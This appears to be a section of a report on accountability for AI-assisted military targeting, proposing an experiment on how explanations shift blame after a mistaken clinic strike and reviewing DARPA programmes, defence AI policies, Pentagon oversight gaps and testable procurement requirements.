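Laypeople are the right participants for some purposes, because they serve on juries, vote, and are often affected by the decisions. A military investigator, however, can request documents, question witnesses and spend weeks on a case, and a disciplinary panel deliberates as a group. Either might correct a first impression that someone filling in an online survey would never revisit. Either might also have loyalties that survey participants lack.

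Stories also remove the uncertainty that makes real cases hard. Participants are told who did what, but investigators of a real strike must work it out from incomplete records. None of these experiments involved a military decision support system, and it is unclear whether their results would hold when the dead are foreign civilians and the operator is a soldier.

A more important limitation for anyone choosing an explanation is that the researchers measured whether blame changed, but had no standard for who or what deserved it. If heatmaps make people blame an app less, that is good if the app worked as well as anyone could expect, but bad if its maker ignored known faults. To test whether an explanation makes blame fairer, a team has to build cases in which it already knows who or what is at fault.

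### A test using the clinic case

The team can write four versions of the clinic story that differ in what went wrong.

| Version | What went wrong | Where the fault should lie |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The file gave the wrong date for an old picture, so the analyst's check found nothing. | Whoever entered or supplied the date |
| Operator | The screen showed the old date in red. The analyst dismissed the warning with nine minutes to spare. | The analyst |
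| Organisation | The commander had cut the time for each flag to 20 seconds, too little to open the file. | The commander |
| Bad luck | The picture and the list were up to date and everyone made their checks. A medical team moved in overnight. | Nobody |

All participants first read the same short report about a strike that hit a clinic. The system had flagged the clinic, and an analyst and a legal adviser had approved the strike. One group reads nothing more. A second group also gets a technical explanation with the score of 0.9, the threshold of 0.6 and the fact that the system would not have flagged the building without the vehicle traffic. The third group instead gets answers to the eight questions for one of the four versions, including what the model relied on. The team should keep the two explanations about equally long, so that it doesn't mistake the effect of reading more for that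 of better content.

The technical explanation is the same in every version because the model received the same inputs each time, so it can't help anyone work out whether the data, the analyst or the commander was at fault. If the second group blames the analyst more than the first does, the explanation has shifted blame without giving any evidence about the analyst's conduct.

Participants then rate, from 0 to 100, how much blame each of these parties deserves: the analyst, the adviser, the commander, the imagery supplier, the developer, the software and the clinic's staff. Separate ratings are better than dividing a fixed total, which would force participants to blame one party less to blame another more. Next, they say what should happen to each person, such as nothing, retraining or dismissal, because their blame ratings may not match the consequences they want. Finally, the team tells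 them that software can't bear blame and asks for the ratings again, to see who receives the blame they had assigned to it.

Participants should only then answer yes-or-no questions about each person's knowledge, duties and alternatives. Nguyen and colleagues asked such questions first, which made sure that their jurors had read the story. In this test, asking them first would prompt every group to think through the steps of blame, which would give the other groups part of what the third group's explanation is meant to provide.

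### Setting the benchmark

Before anyone takes part, an expert panel reads the full file for each version and rates the people involved. A participant's error is the average distance between their ratings and the panel's. Suppose that in the data version the panel gives the analyst 10, the adviser 5, the imagery supplier 70 and the commander 25. A participant with no explanation gives them 60, 40, 20 and 35. The distances are 50, 35, 50 and 10, so the error for these four is about 36 points. Another participant, who read the eight answers, gives 20, 10, 60 and 35, so the error is about 9. The team should also report the error for each person being rated, because an explanation could improve the average while making the analyst's rating less accurate.

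Whoever sets the benchmark decides what counts as fair, so the armed force shouldn't appoint only its own officers and lawyers to the panel that sets it. They have a reason to protect commanders, just as the supplier's engineers have a reason to protect the software. A reasonable membership might include an experienced targeting analyst, a military lawyer from outside the unit, an accident investigator, a moral philosopher and someone nominated by an organisation that represents civilian victims. Nobody who helped design the explanations should take part.

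Outcomes can bias experts too. The panel could first judge each person's conduct without knowing what the building was, then learn about the clinic and rate it again. If members blame the analyst much more the second time, although the conduct is the same, they should have to justify the difference.

Panel members will also disagree about some things that facts cannot settle, such as how far time pressure excuses a soldier. The team can then use the range of the panel's ratings and count a participant's rating as an error only if it falls outside that range. In some cases the panel may agree only on an order, for example that the analyst deserves more blame in the operator version than in the data version. An agreed order is still a useful benchmark, and it is easier to defend than an exact number.

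A deeper objection is that experts have no special authority over blame. Lima and colleagues point out that rules which ignore public opinion can become law that nobody recognises. If members of the public have read all the facts and still disagree with the panel, the panel may be wrong. The team could check by giving the full file to a citizens' jury with several days to question witnesses and deliberate. Where the panel and the jury differ, the team should report results measured against both judgements.

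### How many people to test

For two groups of equal size, the approximate number needed in each is

n = 2 (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here *d* is the smallest difference worth detecting, in standard deviations. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, which is a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size *d* if it exists. With *d* at 0.3, the formula gives 2 × 7.84 / 0.09, or about 175 people per group. If errors have a standard deviation of 15 points, a *d* of 0.3 is 4.5 points on the blame scale.

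The text for the no-explanation group is the same in every version, as is the text for the technical-explanation group, so the team needs only one of each. The eight answers require four more groups, one per version, which makes six groups of 175, or 1,050 people. If 5% fail the attention checks, the team should recruit about 1,110, but if as many drop out of the analysis as in the study by Tobia and colleagues, it will need about 1,600.

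Smaller effects take more people to detect. A difference of 0.25, as in the first mushroom experiment, would take about 250 people per group, and a difference of 0.2 would take more than 390. Testing several comparisons also raises the chance of a false alarm. If the team compares three groups and divides the 5% false-alarm rate among the three comparisons, it needs about 233 people in each group. It should choose and publish the main comparison, the exclusion rules and the benchmark before collecting any data.

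### Results that should stop a release

An average improvement isn't enough to pass. Designers should revise the explanation if any of the following applies, even if readers say they like it.

| Result | What is wrong | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Blame moves to the analyst in the data version. | The explanation creates a moral crumple zone. | State what the analyst could see, and who supplied the date. |
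| The analyst gets about the same blame in the data and operator versions. | Readers aren't using the evidence about knowledge. | Put the difference first, and cut details that don't affect it. |
| The analyst's blame falls in the operator version. | The explanation works as an excuse. | Say plainly that the analyst saw the warning and had time to act. |
| Blame moves from people to the software. | Readers see the system as an agent. | Name the people who chose and configured it. |
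| Blame of the clinic's staff rises. | Readers treat victims as if they had control. | Separate the victims' circumstances from the attackers' choices. |
| Blame of the commander falls when the software is described in more parts. | The amount of detail is changing the judgement. | Describe the software as one system unless a particular part failed. |
| Readers become more confident but no more accurate. | The explanation reassures without informing. | Say what is still unknown. |

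An explanation that passes a test with the public still needs to be tested with the people who will use it to judge others, such as investigators and commanders. Few of them will be available, so each person can judge several versions, and the team can compare that person's answers across versions. About 34 people are then enough to detect a difference of half a standard deviation between versions. But after the first version people know what to look for, so the team should vary the order and analyse everyone's first answers separately.

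When a version fails, the team should revise it and test it on new participants, since the old ones already know the case. The team should also keep the failed results. If the armed force later uses a screen or report that, in testing, led readers to blame the analyst for someone else's bad data, investigators will want to know who had seen those results.

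## Writing social and moral requirements into a defence programme

A supplier has little reason to pay for tests like these unless its contract requires them. Before buying a system, an armed force therefore has to decide what explanations must achieve and state those requirements precisely enough that a system could fail to meet them. An early American research programme carefully defined what makes a good explanation, but its definitions covered only the user and the software.

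### DARPA's Explainable AI programme

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran its Explainable AI programme from 2017 to 2021. Gunning and Aha (2019), in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, describe its goal as enabling end users to understand, appropriately trust and effectively manage AI systems. The intended users included people such as an intelligence analyst who has to decide which of a system's recommendations to pursue. Appropriate trust meant relying on a system when it was right and doubting it when it was wrong.

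Eleven teams built explainable systems. Five worked on data analysis, where software picks out items of interest for an analyst. Three worked on autonomous systems, such as simulated drones, and three worked on both. Some teams tried to make neural networks learn features that people can recognise. Others built models that people could read directly, or inferred a readable model from the behaviour of an opaque one, as LIME does.

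A separate team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation. In its model, a good explanation gives users a more accurate picture of how the system works, which helps them do their task and judge when to rely on the system. Experimenters can measure each step by asking users how satisfied they are, having them predict what the system will do in new cases, scoring their work, and checking whether they trust the right recommendations. The evaluation plan compared full explanations, partial explanations, no explanations and a standard system that could not produce explanations.

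Measuring satisfaction separately from performance was sensible, because people can like an explanation that doesn't help them. But the teams' test problems included StarCraft II, Atari games and videos of people cooking. Nobody gets hurt in these, so there was no reason to ask who was at fault.

Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021) reviewed the programme after it ended and found that users preferred systems that explained their decisions. But explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for users to need them, and the effort of interpreting an explanation could make performance worse. Explanations helped most when the AI was wrong or the case was unusual. The clinic analyst faced such a case but had only ten minutes to deal with it.

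DARPA listed six questions that users should be able to answer. The table compares them with the questions people ask before they blame someone.

| DARPA's question | Nearest question about blame | What DARPA's question leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Why did you do that? | What reasons did people give? | The operator's reasons for agreeing |
| Why not something else? | What alternatives did each person have? | Whether the operator could refuse or delay |
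| When do you succeed? When do you fail? | What did each person know, and what should they have known? | Whether anyone told the operator |
| When can I trust you? | Who had the duty to check? | Whose job it is to check when trust isn't justified |
| How do I correct an error? | What can be repaired? | Redress for the people harmed |

In DARPA's list of six questions, "you" always refers to the software. Three of the eight questions about blame have no counterpart in it: what happened, who contributed and which rule applied. This isn't a flaw in the research, because DARPA wasn't trying to help anyone assign blame. But a procurement team that copied the six questions into a contract could be unable to investigate a strike even if the contract were fully met.

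### What current policies require

Military policies on AI do mention responsibility. The US Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles in February 2020, under which AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Its Directive 3000.09, last rewritten in January 2023, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Britain published its principles in 2022 and added more detailed instructions in JSP 936 in November 2024. NATO agreed on principles in 2021 and kept them when it revised its AI strategy in 2024.

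The German white paper *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) is more specific about what operators would see. Anneken, Burkart and colleagues at the defence manufacturer HENSOLDT and the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB apply five principles of their own to three imagined missions. The paper is a proposal and doesn't bind the German armed forces.

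| Text | On explanation and traceability | On responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| US ethical principles | Staff need an "appropriate understanding of the technology", with "transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources" and documentation. | People must exercise "appropriate levels of judgment" and remain responsible. |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Interfaces must be "readily understandable to trained operators". | Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". |
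| UK principles | The means of understanding a system must be "an explicit part of system design". | "Human responsibility for AI-enabled systems must be clearly established". |
| NATO principles | AI must be "appropriately understandable and transparent". | "Clear human responsibility shall apply". |
| German proposal | Users must understand a result and "the process how the result was derived". | "The human user as decision maker is ultimately responsible". |

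Several of these rules are almost impossible to fail because they require "appropriate" understanding or judgement without specifying how much is enough. The British wording on system design is more useful in a contract because a buyer can check whether the design includes a way for people to understand the output.

Directive 3000.09 may not help with decision support, because it governs weapons and may not cover software that only recommends targets for people to approve. The terms are also in dispute. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argues that the Pentagon should update its definitions because nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

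In January 2026, the Secretary of Defense issued a strategy for an "AI first" force that changed the emphasis of American policy. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the strategy defines responsible AI as using models free from usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. It also makes the objectivity of models a primary criterion for buying them. Neither point concerns whether anyone can account for a decision. The strategy also directed the Pentagon's AI office to bring existing policy into line with it, so a project should write the duties it needs into its own contract and not just refer to the principles.

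The British Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork Responsible AI Senior Officers Report 2025* (2025) describes an ethics panel, set up in 2021, whose experts scrutinise and challenge the ministry's AI policies. But Overton criticises the ministry in *Autonomous military targeting* (2026) for failing to record civilian harm. Without such records, the ministry can't know how often it has civilian harm to explain.

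The German paper shows both the value and the limits of writing principles into an interface. In its first scenario, a submarine's software can't classify a nearby ship as civilian or military. It scores a civilian training ship at 28% and a patrol boat at 20%, and alerts the officer that the classification needs human help. A heatmap shows that the military score comes from an object on the bow. The officer zooms in, recognises a whaling harpoon and dives to avoid a collision. The software logs each click so that others can review the decision later.

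This is a good use of a saliency map, because the officer can check what it highlights against a live picture, which the clinic analyst didn't have. In another scenario, an assistant flags an enemy vehicle as an invalid target because it has stopped beside a school. This works only if the assistant's map includes the school. Anneken and colleagues acknowledge that outdated information can lead to bad suggestions, but still hold the user responsible because the user can override the software. They extend responsibility to the engineers, but say little about whoever maintains the map. They also treat logged clicks as a way to ensure that decisions were informed, but a click doesn't show that the user understood the information.

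### Measuring ethical difficulty

DARPA is now trying to measure the ethics of autonomous systems directly. DARPA's *ASIMOV* describes a programme to develop benchmarks for how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready an autonomous system is to act in it, but not to build the systems themselves. DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts, each for a different approach, including one for Arizona State University and the University of New South Wales. According to Keller, in *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy*, the programme lasts 24 months, and its rating scale could help military leaders as technology readiness levels do. Those levels rate how close an invention is to practical use.

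DARPA's description of ASIMOV sets out aims and methods but gives no measurements, so a project can't yet require a particular score. *REBAR* (2026), a DARPA-funded paper, proposes an ethical benchmark for the readiness of autonomous systems, which ASIMOV is also meant to measure.

*Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) illustrates how such a measurement might work. In its hypothetical example, an autonomous weapon has to balance force protection (the safety of its own side) against proportionality, which limits the civilian harm an attack may cause for a given military advantage. The weapon simulates many situations, works out how much weight to give each value and then decides whether to fire. The example assumes the weapon already has reliable scores for both values.

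That assumption fails in the clinic case. A system that misclassified the building as a military site would predict few civilian deaths and rate the strike as proportionate, even if its ethical reasoning were perfect. If software sets the weights, an inquiry also has to find out who approved the method.

DARPA calls adherence to the commander's intent a key part of ASIMOV. If a commander allows only 20 seconds for each target, a system that keeps up is following that intent, so a benchmark built on it could miss the commander's fault. For decision support, testers need to measure how well the software and the people perform together, and whether the commander gave them a workable task.

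### Policy and practice at the Pentagon

Seven of the ten posts in the Pentagon's office for responsible AI were empty in February 2026. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that officials thought the office was unlikely to fill them during a reorganisation. In 2022, the Pentagon listed 64 lines of work for putting its principles into practice, and 29 were still unfinished in April 2026.

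The council that coordinates this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and it still has no charter. Officials blamed other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), Joint Staff officials had trouble coordinating the 2022 plan during this gap, and the Air Force struggled to learn from other parts of the department while building its own oversight system.

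GAO also surveyed ten parts of the department in the summer of 2025, asking each about one AI project. Four respondents said that none of their project's requirements matched the department's tenets for responsible AI. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs, and four said their offices had not identified operational risks. All ten, though, had taken at least one step towards governing their project. GAO warns that ten selected cases can't represent the whole department, which had counted 378 AI projects by February 2026 and probably has more.

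Meanwhile, the military has been using AI much more. A senior official said that Maven had about 50,000 users in January and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said Maven helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the war with Iran.

In August 2025, the Pentagon also placed the office in charge, its AI office, under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. The office had previously reported to the Deputy Secretary of Defense, the department's second-highest official. Andrew Mapes, the AI office's deputy head, told Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the move had made AI more prominent and let the office work faster. He may be right, but working faster doesn't make the office better at checking its own work.

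The office then changed its name to the Super Intelligence Office, following a presidential order in September 2026. Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the office's website now lists only two leaders. Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who runs the Maven programme. An unnamed source said the previous director had left the post and several other senior roles were empty. Investigators inside the department can presumably find out who is in charge, but members of Congress and bereaved families may not know whom to ask.

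The department accepted GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address the staffing problem, but GAO set no completion date. A project manager therefore shouldn't assume that a central office will notice a missing requirement, although these problems don't prove that any particular system is unsafe.

### From requirement to incident review

A project can build the necessary checks into each stage of a system's life. The table uses the clinic system as an example.

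| Stage | What the armed force should do | How to tell whether it has worked |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Decide which of the eight questions the system and the organisation must answer, for whom and how soon | Every requirement comes with a test that the system could fail. |
| Contract clause | Require the supplier to keep old versions, rerun recorded cases and announce updates | The supplier reruns an old case on request before it receives its final payment. |
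| Roles | Name the person who holds each duty, such as updating the list of protected sites | Every duty has a holder with the time and authority to carry it out. |
| Acceptance test | Test operators and software together, within realistic time limits | Independent testers publish or file all results, including failures. |
| Training | Teach operators how the system fails and when they may refuse a target | Operators catch planted errors on the version they will use. |
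| Exercise | Rehearse at a wartime pace, with commanders taking part | Someone stops a planted wrong target before the simulated strike. |
| Incident review | Find out which requirement should have prevented the error or near miss | The force changes the requirement, repeats the test and corrects similar cases. |

The contract is settled early because an armed force has much less bargaining power once it depends on the system. Buyers can also learn from earlier purchases, as GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) urges federal agencies to do. The clause should still apply after the contract ends, since an inquiry may begin years later.

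Vacant posts need a separate rule. If nobody is responsible for the list of protected sites, the unit could lose permission to use the system for new targets until someone takes over. This would make the vacancy a problem for the commander, who can act to fill it. Otherwise the risk falls on an adviser who relies on the list without knowing that nobody updates it.

Acceptance tests need testers who don't depend on the supplier or on the officials who want the system. The Pentagon's operational test office has less capacity for this than it used to. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports that in May 2025 the Secretary of Defense ordered the office to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30, although staffing later partly recovered. A project may therefore have to reserve money and time for outside testers from the start.

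Operators should train with the same team and software version they will use in operation, which also meets Wood's demand for operators who know their system well. Commanders need training too, because operators can't use their right to refuse if a commander punishes them for it. An exercise can test whether operators are able to refuse by having a senior officer demand faster approvals just as the wrong target appears. If the reports of dismissed alerts before the Minab strike are right, an exercise that only checks whether an alert appears would miss the problem.

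### Two requirements that can be tested

The following requirement deals with old sources:

> If a source behind a recommendation is older than the current age limit, or has no date, the approval screen must show this. The software must block approval until a named person has checked a newer source or entered a reason for proceeding. It must store a copy of the screen, any reason entered and the name of whoever set the limit.

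Independent testers enter 300 recommendations that rely on old or undated sources. They choose these at random from all types of source and all routes to approval. The system passes only if it blocks and records every one. If it failed in 1% of such cases, it would have about a 5% chance of passing (0.99³⁰⁰).

The test can't detect an old picture that carries a recent date, so someone also has to check a sample of dates against the original files. It doesn't assess the quality of the reasons people give for proceeding, so a reviewer outside the unit should read a sample of those reasons every month.

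A second requirement concerns the investigation:

> An investigator who did not build or operate the system must be able to establish from the decision record alone, within two working days, who contributed to a mistaken strike, what each of them knew, what else they could have done, and who had a duty to check.

Testers can simulate 40 strikes, ten for each version of the clinic story: bad data, a careless analyst, a commander who allows too little time, and bad luck. Different investigators then work from the records. A case counts as a success only if every answer is correct, and the system needs 36 successes to pass. A system whose records were good enough in 95% of cases would pass about 95% of the time, compared with about 8% for one whose records were good enough in only 80%.

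The cases in which the commander was at fault are likely to be the hardest, because ordinary logs record little about how the time limit was chosen. Testers should report results for each of the four groups separately. Otherwise a system could pass despite failing four of the ten commander cases.

Each requirement specifies what must happen or what people must be able to do, without mentioning explainable AI, so suppliers can choose the method. A project might add a requirement for technical explanations if its operators have time to use them, and could test how these explanations affect blame with the protocol for the clinic case.

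### Speed, secrecy and cost

Speed has political support. *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026) reports that the president directed the armed forces and security agencies to adopt AI faster. There is also a serious military case for speed. While an analyst waits for a new picture, a missile launcher may move and then fire on the analyst's own side. A force that decides more slowly than its enemy may lose more soldiers or prolong a war in which civilians are dying.

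But checking the targets would take relatively few people. Striking 13,000 targets in 38 days means about 342 a day. If one person spent ten minutes checking each, the work would take 57 hours a day, or about seven people on eight-hour shifts. At an hour each, it would take about 43 people. The true number would be higher, because targets arrive in bursts, the military examines more targets than it strikes, and the work requires trained analysts. Still, a military with more than 100,000 Maven users could probably find enough analysts.

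Buildings don't move, so analysts can check many of them before a war starts and recheck them while it lasts. The argument that full checks take too long is much stronger for mobile targets. A commander could decide in advance which mobile targets operators may approve without the full check, and record that decision under their own name. The Pentagon's 2022 plan treats responsible AI as a way to speed up adoption, because it builds trust.

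Secrecy is a harder problem. An enemy who knew that the system ignores pictures older than 30 days, or that it looks for vehicles near a base, could use this to hide or to lure the system into attacking civilians. A list of failed tests would be even more useful. The armed force can therefore publish the requirement that old sources block approval, but keep the age limit and the test results in a classified annex that cleared investigators and legislators can read.

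Excessive secrecy also harms the military itself. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) describes a Pentagon memo that blames outdated classification and declassification procedures for "dysfunction" that endangers the department's mission. If an analyst can't see a warning because it is classified at a higher level, secrecy makes a strike less accurate as well as harder to investigate.

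The objection about cost is partly right. Most of the Pentagon's 378 or more AI projects don't need 40 simulated strikes, and software that predicts when a truck needs repairs may need hardly any of this. Independent testing is also expensive. The order to shrink the test office projected savings of $300 million a year. Even rerunning old cases takes time on secure computers for classified work, which the Pentagon is short of.

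A project should spend on social and moral requirements in proportion to the harm its system can do. For targeting, this spending is small compared with the price of the software. Filling the seven empty posts in the responsible-AI office would cost $1.75 million a year if each post cost $250,000. That is less than 0.2% of the spending limit on the Maven contract, which the Pentagon has raised to more than $1 billion.
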